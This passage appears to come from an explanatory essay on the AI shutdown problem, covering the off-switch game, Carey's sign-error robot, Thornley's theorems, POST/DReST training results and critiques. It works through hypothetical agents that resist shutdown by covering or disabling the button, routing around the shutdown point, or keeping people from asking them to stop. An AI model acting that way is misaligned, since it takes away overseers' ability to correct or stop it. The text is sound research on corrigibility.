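Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this idea with the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait for a person's decision. The plan's utility to the person is U_a, and shutdown has utility 0. The robot's goal is to maximize the person's utility, but it has only a probability distribution over U_a. The person knows U_a, although she couldn't have written down her whole utility function for the robot in advance.

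Suppose it is five in the afternoon and the coffee robot is considering bringing her a cup. It assigns probability 0.7 to her enjoying the coffee, which would be worth 10 to her, and 0.3 to the coffee keeping her awake all night, which would be worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching off has 0. If the robot asks first and she never makes a mistake, she will accept the coffee if it is good for her and refuse it if it is bad. Asking therefore has the highest expected utility, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the robot asks.

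The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{E[U_a],\,0\}$$

Here π(u) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth u to her. In the example, Δ is 7 − 4 = 3.

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, meaning that she allows a plan exactly when U_a is at least 0. Δ is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan would be good or bad for her. By waiting, the robot gets the larger of U_a and 0, while acting at once always gets U_a and switching off always gets 0. Waiting therefore can't do worse, and it does better whenever her decision would correct the robot's own choice. In the example, she prevents a loss of 10 with probability 0.3, so Δ is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

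The theorem holds even for a very confident robot. If the coffee robot were 99 per cent sure that she wanted the coffee, acting would have an expected utility of 9.8 and asking 9.9.

This is another case of the value of information, with the information coming from the person's answer instead of a look down the corridor. Uncertainty about the goal usually makes no difference to what a planner does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent in a Markov decision process that can't learn more about its reward function can replace every uncertain reward with its average and behave the same way. In the coffee example the average is 4, and a robot certain of that value would have no reason to ask. The uncertain robot does have a reason, because the off switch gives it a way to learn more about the goal.

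The game is a type of assistance game, in which an AI helps a person whose preferences it has to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as an assistance game by adding options to block or cause a shutdown.

### What the robot has to want and believe

The robot must aim at the person's utility. If it valued delivering coffee at 10 regardless of what she wanted, it would expect 10 from acting at once and only 7 from asking first, because she would refuse three times in ten. Learning that she would rather sleep would not help it.

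The robot must also be uncertain about the plan's value to her for asking to be better than acting. If it were sure that the plan was worth 10 to her, asking could at best tie with acting, and any chance of a mistaken refusal would make asking worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to the person, in a model where she compares the options with some random error.

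Finally, the robot must treat her decision as evidence about the plan, much as Thorstad argues that a shutdown request is evidence of danger. If it instead thinks that she approves 70 per cent of plans at random, asking has an expected utility of only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and the robot acts without asking.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. The expected utility of asking becomes

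$$0.7\,(1-e)\times 10 - 0.3\,e \times 10 = 7 - 10e$$

This is below 4 when e is more than 0.3, and the robot then brings the coffee without asking. At e = 0.3, a refusal lowers the robot's probability that she wants the coffee from 0.7 to 0.5. If she errs more often, the robot thinks a plan she has refused is still more likely to be good than bad.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers to her only if she is right more often than its own best guess. A robot that was 99 per cent sure of its guess would defer only to someone who was wrong less than one time in 100.

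Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also study a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and allows a plan with probability

$$\pi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u/\beta}}$$

In this formula, e is about 2.718, and a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, she misjudges the plan worth 10 or −10 about 27 per cent of the time, so the robot asks her. If the stakes were 1 and −1, she would be wrong 48 per cent of the time and the robot wouldn't ask. If they were 100 and −100, she would be wrong about once in 22,000 times. This robot consults people only about important plans, which is roughly what they would want. But real people may also misjudge important plans, especially unfamiliar ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the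 Off-Switch Game* (2017) therefore works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that that choice depends on only five statistics.

If the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where π′ is the rate at which her chance of approving rises with the plan's utility, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The other term is the benefit of her knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. If she never errs, a robot with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 10 has an incentive of about 2.3. With a standard deviation of 2, the incentive is only about 0.02.

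Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra deference reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Nalisnick adds in his lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, that a robot with too broad a prior waits for permission every time, which defeats the purpose of automation. He also notes that it may be hard to ensure that the robot carries out the action it proposed.

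The theorem also assumes that asking the person doesn't lower her utility. If the interruption lowers it by more than 3, the coffee robot won't ask. If the robot is 99 per cent sure about the coffee, a loss of more than 0.1 is enough to stop it from asking.

The game also ends after one plan, while switching off a real robot might end its service for good. Suppose the robot expects to add 50 to her utility over the coming year, but thinks she would switch it off over a plan worth −10 without considering that year. It then has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it estimates that this would be a mistake.

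### Can anyone guarantee deference?

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the theorem's assumptions are too strong for it to guarantee deference in practice. He adapts an example from Stuart Russell, in which an AI assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel. Suppose Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. If Alice never errs, asking has 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking has an expected utility of

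$$0.9\,(1-\epsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\epsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\epsilon$$

and Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying, acting strategically or deceiving herself. Better microphones would fix only the mishearing. Designers could try to make Rob certain that people never mislead, but Neth points out that an AI with such a poor model of people would be bad at many useful tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

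The comparison with the value of information is also loose, because an agent that only listens can still overrule what it hears, while one that defers gives up that option. At an error rate of 2 per cent, hearing Alice's answer for free can't make Rob worse off by his own estimate, but he would book the hotel whatever she said.

Some agents might not want to listen, even when the information is free. The theorem that free information can't hurt assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. An expected-utility agent may also avoid it if it thinks it might update badly, which is a reasonable concern for a machine because exact updating is computationally intractable and hardware can fail. This seems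 a smaller worry than misleading answers, though, since a slight chance of a bad update should make the robot avoid information only when it expects to learn little of value.

If Rob's prior is reasonable, a defender of the game can argue that he is right not to defer, because a refusal from Alice is probably a mistake and she really wants the booking. Neth accepts this. But with a strange prior, Rob could ignore a refusal that Alice had good reason to give. Designers would therefore have to specify the right prior over utility functions, which is presumably just as hard as specifying people's utility function correctly, the task the game was supposed to spare them.

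Another reply is that failures to defer may be very rare. Neth answers that nobody has given a good reason to think so, and that even one failure could do permanent harm if the plan were irreversible. His example, also from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot confident enough in this plan, and doubtful enough about people's answers, would go ahead without asking.

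Designers could try giving the robot a bonus for asking. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob expects to gain only 0.32 by booking without Alice's approval, so a bonus of 0.4 would make him ask. But if every utility in the example were 1,000 times as large, the bonus would have to be 1,000 times as large. The bonus must therefore grow with the stakes, which are highest for the plans that people would most want to check.

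### A wrong rule for learning the goal

Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty doesn't let people correct a mistake in how the agent learns its goal. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would be uncertain about its goal and would try to learn more, for instance whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied. But it would still resist being switched off, because it could then no longer use drugs to satisfy people. It would treat their protests as evidence that they were dissatisfied at the time, which might only give it a reason to drug them sooner.

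The robot may also have other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about her utility. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the coffee robot could cover its button and read her sleep records, which would settle whether she should have the coffee. Doing this has an expected utility of 7, compared with 6 for asking her if she errs one time in ten. Once the robot has learned everything it can, her decisions can no longer change its estimates, so it has no reason to wait for them.

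If the robot has learned her utility correctly, this does little harm, since it will do what is best for her anyway. The danger is a robot that has learned the wrong utility and is now sure of it, which is the case people need a shutdown button for.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of a programming error in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if an unknown number θ is 0, and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is true. In one robot in ten, the programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates 54 instead of −50. A faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the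 person recommends can change its choice.

A faulty robot meets θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected utility of using these robots. The best possible results in all the other cases contribute only 1.45, so people would do better not to use the robots. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot has no reason to obey.

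Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one instead. The utility is then 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, so the expected utility is 0.9. But if a faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where she could give the order, it takes that route and the expected utility is negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down as well as faulty ones. A simple version of utility indifference succeeds if the detour leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off, perhaps because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

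Smitha Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Carey replies that a different bug could defeat this safeguard. If the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, it will predict perfectly that the person orders "that action", pass the check, and then carry out the bad one forever.

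Carey's argument covers wrong priors and other subtle errors, as well as crude sign errors that testing would probably catch. A shutdown button is meant for the errors that testing misses. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, so its designers still have to set its utilities correctly.

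### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The person in the original game knows everything relevant to her decision. In practice, a capable AI may have more sensors than a person and process their data faster. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets each player see only part of the situation. The paper found that even if the person is perfectly rational and the AI shares her goal, the best joint strategy sometimes requires the AI to act without asking.

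In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these utilities:

| Her system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
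|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code has utility 0. If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses with version 1.0, because running the code then has an expected utility of −1, and accepts with version 2.0, because the expected utility is then 2. This strategy's average utility over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

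They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code. She can then infer that any code it asks about is modern, so she accepts with version 2.0 and refuses with 1.0. This strategy is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, more than any strategy in which the assistant always asks.

If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make the right decision every time, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the human already has all the relevant information that the AI has. If the AI has all the relevant information that the human has, it never needs to ask.

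Between these extremes, giving the person better information can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask about both kinds of code. When she sees the whole number, it does best to run one kind without asking. Her extra information lets them divide the decisions better, which raises the expected utility from 1 to 4/3. More communication can also reduce deference. In another of their examples, adding one message to those the AI can send changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

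This isn't obviously bad, since the AI acts without asking only when doing so gives the person more utility on average. Garber and colleagues reply that the utility function in the model may leave out some of what she cares about, so an AI that maximizes it could still avoid a shutdown she would want. They also don't know how often such cases arise outside their examples. But the result undermines the assumption that people can make an AI more willing to defer just by becoming better informed.

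*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* responds to this problem by making deference an explicit goal instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. The proposed agent has five separate utility functions, which cover deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing its task. They have a strict order of priority, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. The paper claims to prove that such an agent accepts shutdown in a single round of the partially observable game. It also derives an upper limit on the probability of violations over many steps, which holds even if the agent has learned each utility function slightly wrong.

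## Does the problem go away if the agent does not maximise expected utility?

Most of the proposals so far change what the agent values or how sure it is of its goal, but the agent still chooses by expected utility. Thornley asked whether an agent that chose differently could avoid the shutdown problem. He proved three theorems about when agents interfere with their shutdown buttons, none of which requires all the axioms behind expected utility. Designers can be sure that an agent will leave its button alone only if it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions, so they can use those conditions as a checklist.

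### Acting on a preference about the button

The first theorem covers the choice between leaving the button alone, trying to prevent a press and trying to cause one. These actions affect what follows only by changing the probability of a press. A robot that delivers coffee well also makes a press less likely, but that doesn't count as interference under the theorem.

Thornley assumes six conditions:

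- Option Set Independence. Whether the agent prefers one lottery to another doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
- Backward Induction. The agent predicts what it would do at the next step, and uses this to work out what each present action leads to.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to influence the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, then moving probability from one to the other inside a larger lottery makes no difference to it.
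- Transitivity. This is the same condition as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- Better Chances. The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one.

The list doesn't include completeness or continuity, and the agent doesn't need a utility function. The fourth condition resembles independence but is slightly weaker. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes will usually violate both.

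Let X_on be the lottery the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and X_off the lottery it expects if somebody does. By Backward Induction, an action that leads to a press with probability p gives the agent

$$(1-p)\,X_{\text{on}} + p\,X_{\text{off}}$$

Strictly, X_on after leaving the button alone differs from X_on after trying to prevent a press, because the agent's past actions are part of the outcome. The third and fourth conditions make the agent indifferent between such outcomes, so given Transitivity, we can ignore the difference in the proof. The three actions then differ only in p. If the agent prefers X_on to X_off, Better Chances implies that it prefers the action with the lowest p, so it tries to prevent a press. If it prefers X_off, it tries to cause one. Thornley assumes here that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available action.

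For each condition, he asks whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would make the agent easier to shut down. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and Better Chances seems necessary for any sensible choice under uncertainty. Agents might manage without Transitivity or the fourth condition, but it is hard to see how this would help.

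Violating Option Set Independence is more promising. Thornley says utility indifference does this, because the agent's compensation for a shutdown depends on what it could otherwise have achieved. If lukewarm coffee is the best alternative, the robot ranks shutdown equal to lukewarm coffee. If hot coffee is also available, it ranks shutdown equal to hot coffee and therefore above lukewarm. But utility indifference has the faults that Soares and colleagues found, such as the unstoppable trolley.

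The first theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between X_on and X_off. The second theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build.

### Why useful agents usually have a preference

Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and completeness, and it has no preference between X and Y. Because its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between them. By Thornley's second theorem, if the agent prefers some option to X, it also prefers that option to Y, and if it prefers X to some option, it also prefers Y to that option. The same holds with X and Y swapped.

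He illustrates this with an agent that runs for either a short or a long time and discovers between zero and five facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least between runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. Since it prefers three facts to two in long runs, it must then prefer three facts in a long run to three in a short run. The agent can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, it can therefore be indifferent about at most six, and it has a preference about at least 30.

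A real agent's preferences would be less tidy, but Thornley's argument requires only that a useful agent prefer more facts to fewer in most cases. The more finely the agent distinguishes between runs of the same length, the more often it will have a preference between runs of different lengths. When it has such a preference, the first theorem implies that it will try to influence the button if doing so has no other effects.

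### What a patient agent would give up

Interfering usually takes time or energy that the agent could have used for its goal. The third theorem concerns how much of that time or energy an agent would give up. Suppose the coffee robot can deliver five cups today and five tomorrow. It is patient enough to prefer four today and seven tomorrow to five and five, and it prefers five and five to six today and three tomorrow. We can then compare five and five with delivering five cups today and being off tomorrow.

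- If the robot prefers five and five to the shutdown, then by Transitivity it also prefers four and seven to the shutdown. It would give up a cup today to avoid being off tomorrow.
- If it prefers the shutdown to five and five, it also prefers the shutdown to six and three. It would give up a cup today to be off tomorrow.
- If it is indifferent, both are true.

Completeness rules out any other case. In general, the agent's patience is given by

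$$(i-e,\;j+ke)\;\succ\;(i,\;j)\;\succ\;(i+e,\;j-le)$$

where i and j are its utilities at an earlier and a later step, e is the amount it gives up or gains early, and ke and le are the amounts it gains or gives up later. A more patient agent has these preferences with a smaller k and l. For any given later gain, it will therefore give up a larger e. The theorem also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two runs if they have the same utilities at every step and the button is pressed at the same time, or not at all, in both.

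Thornley gives an example with larger numbers. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't mind whether a shutdown comes before or after a step in which it discovers nothing. It would then give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step.

Designers could make the agent less patient by having it discount later rewards more heavily, but this would also make it bad at any task that takes time. Thornley thinks this approach depends on whether people can ensure that interfering with shutdown always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. The theorem shows only that the agent would prefer to make some trades of this kind, not that it will find a way to make one.

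### An agent that someone has asked to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent before anybody has asked it to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but drops them when told to. The dog's preference before a command doesn't determine its preference afterwards.

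A request to shut down may change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the coffee robot thinks that carrying on has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a fire, which has utility −1,000, and will otherwise deliver hot coffee. V_on is then about 9 and V_off is 0, so it prefers to stay on. Suppose also that people ask it to stop in 90 per cent of the cases where a fire is coming and 1 per cent of the others. A request then raises the robot's probability of a fire to about 8 per cent and lowers V_on to about −73. Thornley's theorem still applies, but it now implies that the robot will seek shutdown.

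This depends on the robot's utility function. If a fire lowered utility only by preventing the coffee from arriving, the fire would have utility 0 and V_on would still be about 9 after the request.

Thorstad also argues that a request to stop changes what the agent's actions mean. An agent that cares about people's wishes might not mind whether it covers its button when nobody has asked it to stop, but it would mind defying a request. It would therefore violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation in the cases that matter, where someone has asked it to stop.

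Thornley had already explained why he wouldn't rely on training an agent to dislike button manipulation. If designers lower the robot's reward whenever it blocks someone's path to the button, the robot may learn to dislike blocking paths without learning to dislike manipulation in general. It could still hide its behaviour, give misleading arguments, make threats, build a decoy or get another agent to block the button. The designers could train against each of these, but a capable agent might find a method they hadn't thought of. The third theorem suggests that a patient agent would give up a lot to find one.

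The dislike could also be too weak. A robot that never touches its button for one cup might touch it for a million. Thornley wrote in 2024 that nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell how general or how strong such a dislike was.

Thorstad replies that designers need to train this particular aversion only if the agent would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically told it to stop. Thornley argues for the much weaker claim that it is hard to make an agent that always does what people want. An agent could sometimes fail to do what people want, as Thorstad says his dog does, and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe.

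This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict catastrophe, which is Thorstad's target. It is less persuasive as a reason to rely on the agent's good will, because if something has gone wrong with the agent's goals, its concern for people's wishes may have gone wrong too. Many shutdown requests also wouldn't signal danger. If people want to switch the robot off to give it a different goal, their request gives it no reason to think that stopping would better serve its present goal.

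A related suggestion is to make following instructions the agent's main goal, so that obeying a shutdown command is part of its task. This goal is probably easier to specify than everything people value, and language models already understand instructions well. But an agent can understand an instruction without aiming to follow it, so designers would still have to train that goal into it reliably.

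### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The second and third theorems both require completeness, the condition that is hard to defend with money-pump arguments. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to violate completeness by having Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown.

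A fact-finding agent of this kind prefers five facts to four when both runs are short or both are long. But it has no preference in any of the 36 comparisons between a short run and a long one, and these are preferential gaps rather than cases of indifference. The first theorem's Better Chances condition implies that the agent also has no preference between a higher and a lower chance of shutdown when nothing else differs.

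That isn't quite enough to protect the button, because an agent with no preference could still choose to interfere. Suppose the coffee robot can deliver one cup an hour for eight hours, but somebody may switch it off at noon, after four hours. It can spend an hour of the morning fixing a tray over its button, which lowers the chance that the button is pressed from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Choice | Cups if someone presses at noon | Cups if nobody does | Chance of a press | Expected cups |
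|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Cover the button | 3 | 7 | 0.1 | 6.6 |

A robot that maximizes expected cups covers its shutdown button, but a robot with POST preferences leaves the button alone. It compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. Covering the button loses it a cup in either case, and it doesn't count the greater chance of a long run as a gain.

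Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a property he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. In the example, covering the button scores one cup less whatever weights we give the two lengths, as long as the weights don't depend on what the robot does. The robot would still avoid covering it if the tray worked perfectly, or if the afternoon were long enough to deliver 1,000 cups.

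This robot can still plan ahead. Suppose it could instead spend an hour of the morning fetching a trolley, after which it would deliver three cups by noon and ten by the end of a full day. With equal weights, fetching the trolley scores 6.5 and working as usual scores 6, so it fetches the trolley.

But if covering the button took no time and lost no cups, the robot would have no preference and might cover it anyway. Designers would have to make sure interfering always has some drawback, as they would with Hudson's method. Thornley also aims for less than Soares and colleagues did. His definition of the shutdown problem doesn't require the agent to repair a broken button or to make its helpers stoppable, so an agent could satisfy it and still build an unstoppable trolley.

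### Training agents to choose at random

POST describes preferences, but training can only reward behaviour, so Thornley treats random choice between a short run and a long one as a sign that the agent prefers neither. This assumes that an agent never takes an option when it prefers another. To rule out indifference, we can add a coin to one of the runs. An indifferent agent would then always choose that run, while an agent with a preferential gap might keep choosing at random.

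In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to behave this way in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes. The agents moved from square to square collecting coins, and could delay their shutdown by stepping on a button.

The agents learned from a reward called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same maze many times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. In a simplified version, the reward for a run is

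$$R = \lambda^{n}\,\frac{c}{m}$$

where c is the number of coins the agent collected, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, n is how often it has already chosen that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Because the reward divides by m, a long run with many coins doesn't earn more than a short run with few.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects every coin it can. Over ten runs, an agent that always chooses the longer length earns about 6.5. An agent that chooses between the two at random, with equal probability, earns about 8.0 on average. Strict alternation would earn even more, but an agent that can't remember its earlier runs can't alternate, so its best policy is to choose at random.

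The researchers measured two things. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is:

$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_{l} \Pr(l \mid \pi)\,\log_2 \Pr(l \mid \pi)$$

Here π is the agent's policy and l is a length. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer run 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always makes the same choice scores 0.

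Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_{l} \Pr(l \mid \pi)\,\frac{E_\pi[C \mid l]}{\max_{\pi'} E_{\pi'}[C \mid l]}$$

where C is the number of coins. Suppose an agent chooses each length half the time, collects the only coin in the short run, and collects three of the four in the long run. Its Usefulness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

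The simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral, so the reward can produce the intended behaviour in a small maze. But an agent in a maze has few ways to resist shutdown and no people to deceive.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks, and to language models. The fine-tuned language models include Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are small by current standards. Both kinds of agent remained neutral and useful in situations they hadn't encountered in training.

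The researchers then gave the language models a different test, in which a model could influence when it would shut down by giving something up. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, DReST training lowered the share of answers that influenced shutdown in all four models tested. The share was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models fine-tuned on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where a model could expect to gain little by influencing its shutdown.

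The results differ between versions of the paper. According to a summary of the July 2026 version by Cullen and colleagues, the training roughly halved the probability of influencing shutdown and nearly eliminated the cases where this was most likely.

These results are encouraging because nobody had trained the models on that test. But a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence its shutdown, however much it expected to gain. Halving the probability is well short of that, and small models' answers to test questions are weak evidence about a capable agent that can act on its own.

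### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's other objection is that neutral agents do worse whenever a longer run would do more good. He compares them with a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be better off having kept the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man overlooks that keeping the money makes jail more likely. In the same way, a neutral agent does its best in a run of any given length but ignores its power to make the run longer.

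In his example, a run in a gridworld lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button every time and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 on average. Yet both have a Usefulness of 1. If the long run had 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 50.5.

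The loss in coins can therefore be as large as we like, but the proportion lost is limited. An agent that chooses between two lengths with equal probability gets, on average, at least half of what the better one offers. With ten lengths, it might get little more than a tenth.

Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins captures usefulness in the ordinary sense better than their Usefulness measure does. He interprets this as trading some competence for safety. The earlier paper, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, argues that preferences between runs of the same length can still make an agent pursue its goals effectively.

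How much this matters depends on who controls the length of the run. If people decide when the coffee robot stops, they can leave it on for as long as it is useful, and they lose very little from its neutrality. In Thorstad's gridworld the agent decides, which a shutdown button is supposed to prevent. The loss would be more serious if a breakdown also counted as the end of a run. The robot would then see no benefit in giving up a cup to recharge its battery before it went flat. Designers might avoid this by counting only button presses as the end of a run, but the agent would have to learn that distinction too.

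### Ranking obedience above the task

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) that a safe AI needs all three. Their case for uncertainty is the off-switch result that a robot has no reason to defer to a fallible person if it is certain of her utilities.

In this paper, the person has incomplete preferences, whereas Thornley wants the agent to have them. Suppose she cares about enjoying her coffee and sleeping well. Coffee scores 8 for enjoyment and 2 for sleep, and no coffee scores 3 and 7. Neither option is better on both counts. If the robot makes her choose, she might weigh enjoyment and sleep differently each time, and choose coffee on Monday but not on Tuesday.

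A person who has to choose between options she can't compare looks to the robot like somebody who makes mistakes, even if she is perfectly rational. If the robot is also certain of her utilities, it will stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that letting her say that she can't compare the options removes this problem. With a rational person, deferring is then never worse than acting at once or doing nothing. They also criticize the usual way of training language models on human preferences, because it makes people choose between two answers even when they can't compare them.

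The remaining term, non-Archimedean, concerns how utilities add up. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, which means enough small gains always outweigh any single loss. If designers give the coffee robot a bonus for obeying a shutdown command, the bonus must grow with the number of cups at stake, just as a bonus for asking permission must, so no single finite bonus always works. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 8, so the robot would no longer prefer hot coffee to lukewarm.

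Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexicographic utility, which ranks options as a dictionary ranks words. The robot first compares how well the options obey the person's instruction, and considers the task only if they tie:

$$(1,\,0) \succ (0,\,1000), \qquad (1,\,10) \succ (1,\,8)$$

The first number in each pair is 1 if the robot obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is its utility from coffee. An obedient robot still prefers hot coffee to lukewarm. The ranking violates the continuity axiom, because no chance of 1,000 units of coffee, however large, could make up for even a small chance of disobeying.

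The utility function has to include the person's instruction, so that the robot prefers being off when she says "shut down" and being on when she doesn't. Benavoli and colleagues warn that a robot might not learn this from examples. If the training data don't record what she asked for, the robot will learn whichever preference is more common in the data, and may then always prefer being on or always prefer being off. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building this preference for following the instruction into the robot and letting it learn only the task from data, but they leave open how to do this in practice.

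Strict rankings cause trouble when results are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with "do not kill" at the top of its list might refuse to fetch coffee by car, since any drive carries some risk of killing someone. They think a shutdown command is easier to handle because its meaning and consequences are clearer. But their model treats obedience as something the robot can choose directly. A real robot could only make its future obedience more or less likely, and if it ranked obedience first, it would give up any amount of coffee to lower the chance of disobeying by one in a billion. It could keep checking endlessly for ways to lower that chance, a problem Soares and colleagues also worried about.

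The model also assumes that the value of the task doesn't depend on whether the robot shuts down. This is false for the coffee robot, since no coffee arrives after a shutdown. It gets (1, 10) if nobody asks it to stop and (1, 0) if somebody asks and it obeys, so it prefers that nobody asks. Thornley's first theorem doesn't need continuity, so it still applies if the robot doesn't mind manipulating people. The robot would obey every shutdown command it received, but it would try to keep people from giving one.

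## Do present AI systems behave like expected-utility agents when told to stop?

Most AI agents today are built around a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score z for every token it could write next, and the scores become probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is a temperature, as in MuZero's choice of moves. Software draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To turn the model into an agent, developers add a program that looks for commands in the text, carries them out and adds the results to the text.

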